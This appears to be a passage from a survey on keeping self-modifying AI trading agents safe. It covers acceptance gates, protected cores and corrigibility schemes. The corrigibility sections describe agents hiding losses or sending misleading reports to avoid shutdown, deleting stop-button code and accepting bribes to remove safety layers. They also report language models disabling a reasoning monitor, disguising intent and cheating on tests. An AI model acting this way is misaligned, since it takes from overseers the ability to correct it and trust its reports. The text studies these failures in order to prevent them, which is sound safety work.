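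*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes a rule to guard against edits that let an agent fit the noise in past data. The rule is called "Two-Gate", the same name Cai and colleagues use for theirs. Both rules require a measured improvement, but Cai and colleagues' rule also limits the change on tasks the agent already handles, whereas this paper's rule limits the capacity of the agent's models.

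A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which a family of models can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the agent predicts whether the market will rise from the value of one indicator, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can match any pattern of rises and falls over d + 1 days, provided the indicator has a different value each day. With degree 1,249, the agent could perfectly match five years of history, or 1,250 trading days, even if coin flips had decided every rise and fall, so the match would give no information about the next day.

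The paper proves that a learning guarantee that holds for any source of data survives self-modification if and only if the set of all models the edits could lead to has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough. An agent with one fixed rule cannot overfit, but if it may replace that rule with any other after seeing the results, it can fit anything. Each edit can still look harmless when judged on past data, because raising a polynomial's degree by one never makes the fit worse.

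The proposed rule therefore accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

- The error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest improvement the firm wants.
- The new models belong to a family that the firm fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured error must fall by at least 0.05, for example from 0.30 to 0.25. The old version's true error is then at least 0.28 and the new version's is at most 0.27, so the edit lowers true error by at least 0.01. At that rate, an agent that starts with a true error of 0.30 can accept at most ten edits if no model in the family can do better than 0.20.

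Under this rule, the firm can reuse the same validation data for many edits, because ε already covers every model in the family. But ε is large when data are scarce, since it is roughly proportional to the square root of K/n, where n is the number of validation cases. If the unspecified constant of proportionality is 1, a VC dimension of 50 and 1,250 trading days give an ε of about 0.2. An edit would then have to reduce the measured error by more than 40 percentage points, which is hardly possible for forecasts of daily price movements.

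Language-model agents are even harder to fit into this framework. Limiting the length of the prompt they may edit is a crude way to cap their capacity. If a model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, N different prompts give a VC dimension of at most log₂N. For prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, this is about 16,600, so 1,250 days of data would be too few for any guarantee. Large neural networks often work well on new data despite their high capacity, so an edit that exceeds the cap may still be good. The paper accepts this, but argues that such success gives no general guarantee once an agent can keep increasing its own capacity. It also says that measuring capacity is still an open problem for agents that change several parts at once.

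### A certified score and a preserved goal

All of these rules compare scores, so they protect the intended objective only as far as the scores reflect it. In the earlier example, more data from calm years would only have made the firm more confident in accepting the paragraph that praised bold positions.

Even the limit on changes to handled tasks applies only to scores, so two versions could place completely different orders and show no measured change if the orders scored equally well. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter test that compares how likely each version is to produce each output. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Limiting the average divergence on handled tasks to at most 2δ² guarantees the same gain and also detects new behaviour. But the divergence is infinite if the new version might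 do something the old one never would, so this test would reject many good edits. A firm might reserve the test for behaviour it wants to keep fixed, such as how the agent treats client accounts.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, go further, although they also proposed the capacity cap. They argue that behavioural tests certify only a snapshot of an agent that will keep changing. In their example, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, but its edits to itself gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections while its test results stay good. The firm might not notice until it needed to correct the agent.

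Defenders of testing can reasonably respond to that example by adding the missing property to the test. Wang and colleagues themselves propose measuring how strongly each new version responds to a batch of corrections. Defenders can also point out that a proof, like a test, covers only what someone thought to state.

Cai and colleagues also show how errors in the score affect the guarantee. Suppose that, for any task and any output, the score differs from the value the firm would assign by at most e. If the score rises by γ, that value rises by at least γ − 2e. The guaranteed gain of 0.014 in the score therefore ensures a gain in value only if e is below 0.007. But the deduction of 2e applies only once, however many edits separate the first version from the last. If 50 edits raise the score by 0.2 in total and e is 0.05, the firm still gains at least 0.1.

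This reply is strong if the firm knows e, but e must cover outputs that no earlier version produced. For instance, a firm that never considered that its agent might move losing positions into clients' accounts would have set e too low. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no error budget can fix a badly specified objective or an evaluator that changes along with the agent.

### When the tasks change

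The guarantees also assume that future tasks will resemble the validation tasks, which often fails in markets. Cai and colleagues allow for this by deducting the size of the shift in conditions from the guaranteed gain. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a shift of size d can lower an agent's expected score by at most d. If crashes were absent from the test and later make up 1.4% of trading days, or three to four days a year, the shift is 0.014, which is enough to cancel the guaranteed gain in the earlier example. Over a series of edits, the firm has to deduct the sum of the shifts.

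The agent may also cause the shift itself. Its orders can move prices, and clients may ask for different things once its advice changes. Cai and colleagues provide a correction for this too, but a firm can use it to approve an edit only if the firm can limit the size of the effect beforehand. This may be feasible for small orders in heavily traded shares, but it would be much harder if the agent had learned from a flawed backtest to place huge orders in thinly traded shares.

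*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* assumes a fixed source of data, and its proofs would need different statistical tools if that source changed. One option is to give more weight to past cases that resemble present conditions. This works only if such cases exist, so it can't help with a kind of crash that has never happened.

If a firm instead tested each new version only on recent data, such as the past year's, it would have about 250 trading days. Even if those days were independent, the firm could estimate the failure rate only to within about 0.09 with 95% confidence. In the worked example, an error of 0.01 was already too large for the edit to pass. A longer history would reduce the error, but more of the data would come from conditions that no longer hold.

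## The view that objectives and limits should sit outside the agent's reach

Besides checking each modification with proofs or statistical tests before it goes live, a firm can decide in advance which parts of the system no modification may touch. On this view, an agent may rewrite most of its instructions as long as its limits and the code that scores its results stay in a fixed core. Lenat protected Eurisko's meta-level in this way, and designers of newer systems follow the same principle. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) states that a harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. Xia and colleagues agree that trading agents need position limits and kill switches outside the model's reasoning, but find that the literature rarely describes such controls in enough detail to reproduce.

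### Why a limit inside the agent is not secure

A firm might write a limit into its agent's code and add a check that rejects any edit to it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that this gives no guarantee if the agent can modify all of its own code. They consider a program that can read its full source, evaluate itself and output a replacement. Some sequence of working versions then leads from this program to any other program:

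1. The program stores a piece of text that it does not run. Each version changes this text to the next possible one, until it matches the code of the target program.
2. One last edit replaces the whole program with the stored text.

An agent that can edit its own code could turn itself into a copy without the limit. Adding a check to that code doesn't help, because an edit can remove the check too. The limit is secure only if it is kept where the agent cannot write, such as in separate software or hardware.

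The proof shows that such a sequence exists, but an agent need not follow it. In the first step the program accepts every edit, whereas a realistic agent would judge successors by its present goal and refuse harmful edits. Firms cannot count on an agent to foresee which edits are harmful, so the result is a good reason to keep the limits outside its reach.

Designers disagree about how much to protect. *Hyperagents* (2026) fixes the evaluator, the tasks and the underlying model, and lets the agent edit nearly everything else. *Exo* (2026) separates protected mechanisms from the policies that use them, as operating systems do. Its agent can revise its tools, model calls and memory policy, but not the layer that keeps its history and controls access to resources. In *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent may rewrite its own code after several language models have reviewed the change, and people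 keep an emergency stop. This design allows more kinds of improvement, but it relies on the reviewing models to recognise a bad edit.

### What Steward can change about itself

The most detailed example in trading is Steward, which Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*. It consists of nine language-model agents and a fixed core. Each morning, four analysts read news, company filings, economic data and share prices. A Portfolio Manager uses their reports to set target weights, such as 8% of the portfolio in one company. Ordinary code converts the targets into orders and blocks any purchase that would:

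- put more than 20% of the portfolio in one position or 40% in one sector
- raise net exposure above 90% or make the cash balance negative
- lack a stop-loss order
- follow a loss of 3% or more that day

A Risk Manager agent can then reject or shrink the remaining orders, but it cannot approve one that the code has blocked. A circuit breaker with no language model checks the account every 30 minutes and sells the holdings after a 3% daily loss.

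Each quarter, a reviewing agent called the Meta Reflector reads 90 days of results and proposes up to three changes to the other agents' prompts, each a short addition or the removal of an earlier one. It submits each proposal on a form that specifies the target agent, the operation (add or remove), the text, a justification that cites a number from the results, and its confidence. The software rejects any form whose target is not one of the four analysts, the Portfolio Manager or the Evening Analyst, which reviews each day's trading. The reflector therefore cannot propose changes to the prompts of the Risk Manager or the Position Reviewer, which decides whether to sell existing holdings.

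The form also has no field for code or for a numerical limit. The reflector might conclude that the 20% cap is too low, but it has no valid way to request a higher one. Programmers use the term "type system" for such rules about what data may contain. Restricting the form in this way protects the core better than an instruction to leave it alone, which works only if the model follows it.

A valid form then goes through an acceptance gate, which is also ordinary code. The gate rejects text that is too long, is too similar to an existing addition, or contains words such as "never", "always" or "override". It adds accepted text to a marked section of the prompt and leaves the human-written text unchanged. It also logs every decision and saves each quarter's edits together, so one command can undo them.

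The gate checks the form of an addition but not its meaning. Feng and colleagues ban absolute words because such words could conflict with the hard rules. But the ban would also block the addition "never move the firm's losses into clients' accounts", while allowing "in rising markets, give each new purchase the highest weight the rules permit", which could lead the Portfolio Manager to put 90% of the portfolio into five shares.

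### Scoring by code instead of by the agent

Steward's code computes the result of every trade and forecast from market prices, because language models tend to grade themselves generously. The Evening Analyst judged 134 of 163 graded sales correct. But according to the broker's records, the holdings that agents chose to sell had earned about $800, and would have earned another $19,900 if Steward had kept them until the end of the study. Holdings sold by automatic stop orders had earned $3,700 and would have earned only $700 more. The Evening Analyst's 38 forecasts of whether the market would rise or fall the next day were right 37% of the time. The code put this hit rate into the Evening Analyst's next prompt.

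Feng and colleagues conclude that agents should have less discretion over sales, but the result depends on the period chosen. In the 20 days after a sale, shares that agents had chosen to sell beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.44 percentage points on average, while those sold by automatic stops beat it by 4.06 points, so the automatic stops did worse on that measure. Moving a score into code prevents the agent from inflating it, but people still have to choose a proxy that reflects what the firm wants.

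Part of the scoring is also outside the core. The Evening Analyst labels trades as correct, premature or wrong and assigns a cause to each bad purchase, and the Meta Reflector reads a summary of those causes. The Evening Analyst's prompt is editable, so a modification could change how it labels later trades, and therefore which problems the Meta Reflector tries to fix. A firm could prevent this by adding the Evening Analyst to the protected agents.

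### Five months in a paper account

Steward traded for 102 trading days, from 8 April to 10 September 2026, in a paper account, which is a broker's simulation that uses live prices but no real money. Steward's orders could not move those prices. The account started with $100,000, and nobody intervened in the trading decisions.

Steward gained 5.0%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 12.4%. Steward kept an average of only 56% of its money invested, partly because 180 of its 492 orders never went through. But a mix of 56% in the fund and the rest in Treasury bills would still have gained 7.5%.

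Between 22 June and 29 July, as semiconductor shares fell, a semiconductor fund lost 24.6% while Steward lost 0.3%. Steward did better mostly because the agents had sold their semiconductor shares in May. Feng and colleagues also ran the core without any language model on data from 2015 to 2026. When a simple rule bought the shares that had recently risen most, the core still lost 27% in the same slump.

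The backtest nevertheless shows that the core limits losses. The table gives the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak to a later low) for that rule and for 50 policies that picked shares at random.

| How shares were chosen | Maximum drawdown without core | Maximum drawdown with core | Annual return without core | Annual return with core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (median of 50 policies) | 37% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
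| Biggest recent rises | 61% | 33% | 61% | 41% |

The core reduced the maximum drawdown under all 50 random policies but also lowered returns somewhat. Feng and colleagues chose the 80 companies in 2026, when they already knew which had survived and grown, so the returns are overstated. The comparisons between versions are more reliable.

### One addition refused and one installed

At the end of June, the Meta Reflector found that 14 of 20 purchases graded wrong had gone ahead despite a serious warning in the news. It proposed telling the Portfolio Manager to treat such a warning as a reason to limit the size of a purchase. The gate refused the addition because it was 282 characters long and the limit was then 200.

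Feng and colleagues used replay to find out what the gate had prevented. Steward stores the inputs of its past decisions, so they could run the same input through a prompt with and without the addition. They also reran the unchanged prompt to see how much the model's answers varied by chance. On the mornings with bad purchases, the old prompt again proposed ten such purchases. With the addition, eight of the ten stayed within one percentage point of their old weight. The combined weight of the flagged purchases rose slightly, although the addition should have reduced it. So the refusal did no harm, but the gate had only counted characters and could not detect that the addition was useless. By the next review the limit was 300 characters, so the same text would have passed the length check.

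On 30 September the reflector proposed a new rule for the Evening Analyst, and the gate installed it. If the analyst had listed the same share as a missed opportunity on three or more evenings, it should recommend buying or waiting and name what stood in the way. In replays of ten evenings when the rule applied, with two runs each, the analyst used the prescribed form in 5 of 20 runs with the rule and 0 of 20 without it. It never used the form on four evenings when the rule did not apply. If the rule had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance that all five cases would occur in runs with the rule would be about 2.4%. But the analyst named 25 of 64 recurring missed shares, compared with 26 before. The rule depended on a count of past evenings that the analyst's input did not include.

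Replay seems to be the most useful part of the design for a firm, because it shows within hours what an edit changes. The 56 model calls for the second test cost about $16. Replay could also supplement the statistical acceptance rules, which compare only scores.

The two reviews provide little evidence about goal preservation. The refused addition never took effect, and the gate installed the other one 20 days after the reported trading period ended. The trading results therefore come from a system that had not yet added anything to its own prompts, although its memory changed daily. They are evidence that the limits work, but they can't show whether the agents' goals would survive a series of edits. Further edits could also interact, because each agent can hold only ten additions and the gate deletes the oldest to make room. At three additions a quarter to the same agent, deletions would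 begin within a year, and the first addition deleted could be a caution that later ones depended on.

### What a fixed core cannot judge

AllPath, a personal trading agent that also uses a paper account, revised itself far more often in a test from 11 August to 2 October (Zhang and Li, 2026). Every night the agent reviews its day and may rewrite its strategies, including its rules for buying and selling and its stated reasons for holding shares. AllPath's core prevents the agent from giving itself permission to trade without approval or switching off the monitoring of a strategy.

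For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve these nightly revisions, and accepted four and rejected two. Both rejected revisions had passed every check by code. They would have led the agent to buy more semiconductor shares after a price rise, but the operator thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait. For the next five weeks, revisions took effect automatically if they passed the checks. The agent made 56, and the code rejected none. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days.

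Zhang and Li caution that a removal does not prove a rule was wrong, and note that Zhang was the operator. The case still shows how much a core can leave unchecked. All 56 revisions rewrote a strategy's thesis, and the code could not check whether the new thesis still served the operator's purpose.

A fixed core can also preserve its designers' mistakes. AllPath's first revision corrected a limit on its Nvidia holding. The rule required the position's weight to be below 12, meaning 12%, but the system stored weights as fractions, with 20% recorded as 0.2, so the limit never applied. The agent noticed the error and proposed a correction, which the operator approved. If the limit had been in the core, the agent could not have corrected it, so a firm should at least let its agent report such faults. Steward's reflector reported problems it found in its data to the operators.

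Mistakes in scoring can be more serious because the agent may learn to exploit them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-editing research agent whose core rejects any edit that changes a protected file. Two of the scoring programs its operator had written could still be exploited for a full round of improvement. Tampered test problems also led to the insecure Hyperagents successors described earlier, even though the evaluator was out of the agent's reach.

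### Limits change small slants very little

A limit stops the agent's most extreme actions, but below the limit the agent still does what it wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) work out how much a limit helps in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their model, the right action is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, and the principal's loss is the square of the error. Without a limit, the loss is always b². If the principal knows b and it is at most 0.5, the best cap on the action is 1 − b, and the average loss falls to

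b² − (4/3)b³

Suppose an agent always prefers to hold five percentage points more of a client's savings in stocks than is right for the client. The best cap on the share in stocks is then 95%. It changes the agent's choice only when the right share is above 90%, and it reduces the average loss by about 7%. If the bias is 25 points, the best cap is 75%, and it reduces the average loss by a third. Caps therefore work best against large biases, but a series of small edits is more likely to produce a small bias, at least at first.

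Wang and colleagues raise the related objection that monitoring and sandboxing are incomplete if the agent still controls how it learns and which edits it accepts. Steward partly addresses this by keeping the gate in the core. But a language model still selects which lessons to propose, and the gate cannot detect whether they change the Portfolio Manager's goals.

### When bounded harm is enough

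A defender of the fixed core can reply that a firm may not need to control the agent's aim. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating to a misaligned AI can be rational in a particular context, just as someone might hire a skilled person who charges less than the benefit they bring. Suppose a firm gives its trading agent $10 million and expects it to earn $2 million a year more than the alternative. If the core closes the account after a total loss of $1 million, the firm might reasonably accept some risk that the agent's goal will change.

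This reply is convincing for a trading account with fixed capital, where losses appear in the firm's own records. But the core must limit the total loss, and Steward's circuit breaker measures losses over only one day at a time, so slow losses could fail to trigger it. AllPath's breaker measures the fall from the account's peak and, when triggered, requires human approval for the agent's revisions again, but it never triggered during the test.

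The paper's argument also applies only to limited delegation. It concludes that delegating everything to an AI would require near-perfect alignment.

### An adviser that stays within every limit

Limits on an agent's actions may not prevent harm from biased decisions that stay within those limits. Charles Schwab, an American broker, provides an example of how this can happen with financial advice, although people rather than a self-modifying agent were responsible. Schwab told clients of its robo-adviser, a program that allocates their savings, that a disciplined method determined how much of their portfolio to keep in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own analyses showed that these cash allocations would make clients less money under most market conditions. The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4%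 in cash, and Schwab profited by moving that cash to its affiliated bank, as InvestmentNews reported in *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay clients $187 million.

No position limit would have caught this, because cash is the safest holding. If the rest of a $100,000 portfolio earned four percentage points a year more than cash, holding an extra 10% in cash would cost the client $400 a year, which the client would probably not notice.

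A language-model adviser has more ways to slant its advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that models sometimes recommended specific branded products, although fewer than 3% of the people asking had named a particular fund or share. Conflicts of interest can also affect these choices. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, for instance when a sponsored product costs more than an equally good alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user request of about 30 tokens removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. This makes it plausible that a short edit to an adviser's prompt could introduce a slant.

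Requiring a person to approve each recommendation may not help much. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists' distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (held by whoever controls the information). A reviewer shown three suitable funds may approve one without knowing that the adviser left out a cheaper fourth.

Replay is a better check here than in trading because the firm doesn't have to wait for market results. It could put the same client questions to the old and new versions and use code to compare the fees of the recommended funds. If those fees have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, an average rise of 0.05 points would reach two standard errors with about 290 independent questions per version. The firm would still have to think of measuring fees, and the comparison would miss a shift towards funds that cost the same but suit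 the client less well.

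## The view that goals should stay open to correction

Firms sometimes need to change their agents' goals. A pension fund may decide to stop holding tobacco shares, a new law may forbid a profitable strategy, or a firm may find that its original objective left out the cost of losing clients. An agent that protects its goal as firmly as the realistic agent does will also resist its owner's corrections.

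Some researchers therefore want an agent that keeps its goal when it modifies itself but lets authorised people change that goal. They call such an agent corrigible. A change is authorised if it is made by people the firm has given that power, through a channel the firm has chosen for the purpose. Any other change, such as one made by the agent itself or by an outsider, is unauthorised, even if it improves the goal.

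### What a corrigible agent must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea. A corrigible agent tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. To make this precise, they studied an agent with a stop button and a utility function for its normal work. The agent should:

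- shut down when someone presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it
- have no incentive to press it or to provoke someone into pressing it
- create sub-agents and successors only if they also obey the button
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

The requirement about successors is crucial for an agent that modifies itself, since a stop button is of little use if the agent's next modification can remove it.

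Giving the agent points for shutting down can lead it to avoid shutdown or to seek it, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the trading agent expects 10 points if it keeps trading and 4 if someone stops it, and there is a 30% chance that a compliance officer will do so. Its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If it could remove the risk by sending a misleading report, but would lose one point for doing so, it would score 9 by sending the report. If the reward for shutdown were raised to 20 points, the agent would gain by misbehaving until somebody stopped it.

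### Why indifference falls short

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator, and looked for a way to give the AI no reason to seize the detonator. Soares and colleagues examined a version of his method. When someone presses the button, the agent receives compensation equal to

(expected score if nobody presses the button) − (expected score if somebody does)

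In the example this is 10 − 4 = 6. The agent now expects 10 points whether or not the officer stops it. Sending the misleading report would reduce this to 9, so the agent has no reason to send it.

But the compensation also removes the agent's reason to keep the button working. Suppose an edit would raise the trading score from 10 to 10.01 by deleting the code that listens for the stop signal. If the officer then pressed the button, the agent would go on trading, which scores −40, but the compensation would rise to 10.01 + 40 = 50.01. The agent therefore expects 10.01 whether or not the button is pressed, so it accepts the edit. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept such an edit no matter how small the gain or how great the harm after a button press.

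The agent also chooses as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to gamble recklessly. Suppose a bet yields 10 points or nothing with equal chances, so it is worth 5 on average. The agent could write a small program that presses the button whenever the bet yields nothing. The button then stays unpressed only when the bet yields 10, and because the agent considers only those cases, it values the plan at 10.

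Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would work, because the agent would still look for ways to mislead people without meeting the definition of deception. They concluded that no known design met all five requirements.

### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) attributes part of the successor problem to Soares and colleagues' model, in which the utility function sits outside the world and nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the agent's reward function inside the world, where the agent could edit or lose it. Like the realistic agent, Holtman's agent judges successors by its present reward function, which includes the rules that will apply after a correction.

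Holtman's compensation subtracts what an agent with intact rules would score after the correction, instead of what the successor will score. Suppose an agent would score 10 without a correction. After one, an agent with intact rules would score 4 and a successor with damaged rules would score 1. Under the earlier formula, the damaged successor gets 1 + (10 − 1) = 10, the same as an intact one. Under Holtman's, it gets 1 + (10 − 4) = 7 while an intact one still gets 10, so the agent prefers to keep the rules intact.

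Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public bans petrol cars by pressing a button. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. It can build ten cars per step, or build nine and lobby to delay the ban. Without the safety layer, an agent with enough influence delayed the ban beyond the end of the simulation, but with the layer it did not lobby.

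Such an agent also fails to prepare for a correction it can see coming. In one simulation, it upgraded its petrol production line just before the ban and never used the upgrade. A trading agent with this design might buy a year of data on tobacco shares a week before its mandate excluded them.

The proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function untouched. In Holtman's example of how this can fail, an outsider offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes its own safety layer. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the bribe needed rose to about 5,000 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty would spend too much on protecting itself from unlikely dangers, and it would pay anyone who threatened to alter it.

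The layer does not fully solve the problem of sub-agents either. Holtman added another penalty for situations where the agent could no longer act effectively after a correction, which stopped it from building a second petrol-car factory that nobody could shut down. The penalty would not stop the agent from building an unstoppable factory for petrol engines, because the reward function counted only finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on advanced agents preferring sub-agents they can redirect, but does not prove that they will.

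A firm would probably want to revise its agent's goal more than once. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent with an input terminal through which people can repeatedly update its goal. This design weakens the agent's incentive to manipulate those people, but does not always remove it.

### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single utility function with five and weights them so that the task can never outweigh safety. The weights in the table meet Nayebi's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any irreversible step scores −0.5 or lower on impact.

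| Utility | What it rewards or penalises | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Rewards waiting for approval before acting | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| Switch access | Penalises changing whether the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | Rewards making only true statements | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| Low impact | Penalises closing off future options | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Task | Rewards doing the job well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

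The agent always scores higher by waiting for approval. If it acts without approval, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, which loses it 20 points, and it can gain at most 19 in return (12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task).

Nayebi also gives an upper limit on the risk when the agent learns these utilities imperfectly. With the weights above, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step in a single decision is at most 3.2 × (p + 4m), where p is how far its plan falls short of the best one and m is the largest error in its estimate of total utility. If both are 0.01, the limit is 16%.

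For agents that make many decisions and create successors, the guarantee is much weaker. The theorem requires the agent to discount the future so steeply that one point in the next round is worth less than a tenth of a point now, whatever the weights. Its upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with each further decision, so it soon exceeds 100%. Beyond that point the theorem no longer shows that failure is unlikely, though it may still be. The theorem also assumes that successors inherit the five utilities, because Nayebi defines creating an agent to include copying them.

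An agent that waits for approval before every action would be too slow for most trading. A firm could have a person approve a whole day's plan, but that person would know less about each order. Nayebi writes in a 2026 version of the paper that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and turns it into one that accepts updates:

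1. The agent gets a free option to refuse any update. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of avoiding one, such as misleading the people who send updates.
2. The new goal scores each action by what it would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused updates.
3. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. The agent considers only the score of its present action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

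Suppose the trading agent can report honestly or hide a loss from its reviewers, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Report honestly, accept updates | 7 | 10.1 |
| Hide the loss, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Hide the loss, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

An agent that accepts updates has less reason to report honestly under its original goal, because the firm may respond to the report by changing that goal. With the transformed goal, the agent reports honestly and accepts the update.

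Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own survival and that other people respond to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Interfering with updates must also have some downside for the agent. If hiding the loss had none, it would score the same as reporting it.

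An extended version penalises the agent for creating successors that would resist correction, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create them. For a language-model agent, nobody can list every prompt edit that might create such a successor.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models. They had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson told the models that they could disable the monitor and that their goal was to pass, they disabled it in 73% of cases. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about 90% of the time. The transformation made them accept shutdown but did not improve what they were trying to do, so a firm would have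 to correct that separately. Because the transformed goal was only in the prompt, an agent that could edit its prompt might remove the goal.

### Letting goals change at a controlled pace

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, expects advanced AI systems to revise their own goals. He doubts that unchangeable parts could prevent this, because a capable system would work around them or persuade someone to change them. He proposes metagoals, which are goals about how other goals may change. One metagoal requires each change to be smaller than the last by some factor c below 1:

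distance(new goal, present goal) < c × distance(present goal, previous goal)

The idea comes from the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule for revising goals shrinks the distance between any two goals by at least a fixed factor, then exactly one goal, the fixed point, stays the same under the rule, and repeated revision leads towards it from any starting point. For example, if the trading agent's risk weight starts at 2 and each revision halves its distance from 1.6, the weight becomes 1.8, then 1.7, then 1.65. The total change never exceeds 0.4, however many revisions follow.

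The protection this gives depends on c. If the first change is 0.2, the total change is at most 0.2/(1 − c). That is 0.4 when c is 0.5, but 2 when c is 0.9, which is enough to reduce the risk weight from 2 to zero. The fixed point depends only on the revision rule, so an agent that started with a risk weight of 3 would also end at 1.6, and the firm's original instruction would have no lasting effect. To keep the weight at 2, the firm would have to build that number into the rule.

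Goertzel's other option, moderated goal evolution, lets goals keep changing as long as they change slowly. This gives people time to notice, but it doesn't limit the total change. If the risk weight fell by 0.05 per quarter, it could go from 2 to zero in ten years.

The contraction mapping theorem is a standard, proven result, but its application to a self-modifying AI system is doubtful. Goertzel argues informally that the metagoal would make revisions contract on average, and he says his proofs are only roughly sketched. He also expects random events to keep changing the goal slightly, so it would fluctuate instead of settling completely.

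### Goals that re-form

In his 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel says that in most language-model agents, nothing would restore the goal if someone deleted the sentence that states it. He says that an agent "possesses" a goal if its memories and habits would rebuild the goal after such damage. He reports that checks on deliberate edits cannot stop a goal from wearing away through forgetting or corruption, and that a single approved edit can be too large for self-repair to reverse. If repair between edits always outweighs the disruption from edits and other damage, total drift stays within a fixed limit. The essay leaves the proofs to a longer technical paper, and the experiments are still to come.

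This kind of repair could undo a correction. In a comment on the essay, a reader points out that the mechanism measures how far the agent has moved from its goal, but not whether the move was damage or a justified revision. If a firm deleted an instruction to favour tobacco shares, the agent might rebuild it from years of notes about profitable tobacco trades. Goertzel wants supervised changes of goal to remain possible, but the agent would need a reliable way to recognise them. The firm would also have to change the agent's memory as well as its prompt.

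### Who may correct the agent?

A corrigible agent obeys whoever is authorised, even if that person is wrong. A head of trading whose bonus depends on this year's profit could use the proper channel to cut the risk weight from 2 to 1. Hudson warns that someone could redirect a corrigible system from broadly beneficial goals to private interests, and recommends care over who may update it and what they may change. Holtman notes that an owner may profit from behaviour that the public objects to, and that emergency services might need to stop an agent without asking its owner.

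Firms already have ways to handle this problem with their staff. A firm could let many people stop the agent but require two departments to approve any change to its goal, since a mistaken stop usually does less damage than a mistaken change.

People also have to notice when a correction is needed. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit assumes an overseer who always stops the agent when stopping is the better choice, and Knight's staff were far too slow to do that.

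### What if the agent edits the updater?

An edit to the updater could change which corrections the agent accepts. For example, the updater might shorten "follow instructions from compliance staff" to "follow instructions that improve results". Holtman's agent would reject this edit because it can foresee the effect, but a language model might not. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever resist correction. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, so a firm could run this check after every edit.

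The firm could also keep the stop signal and the means of replacing the prompt in a fixed core, so that it could correct the agent whatever the language model did. This is a strong answer for trading agents in 2026, because they run on computers the firm controls. But the agent would still write many of the reports people use to decide whether it needs correcting. A fixed core cannot ensure that those reports are honest, so the requirement not to deceive people would still matter.

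### Could outsiders misdirect it?

An outsider who gained control of the correction channel could give a corrigible agent a new goal, and the agent would not resist. An agent that guarded its goal would resist changes from both the outsider and its owner.

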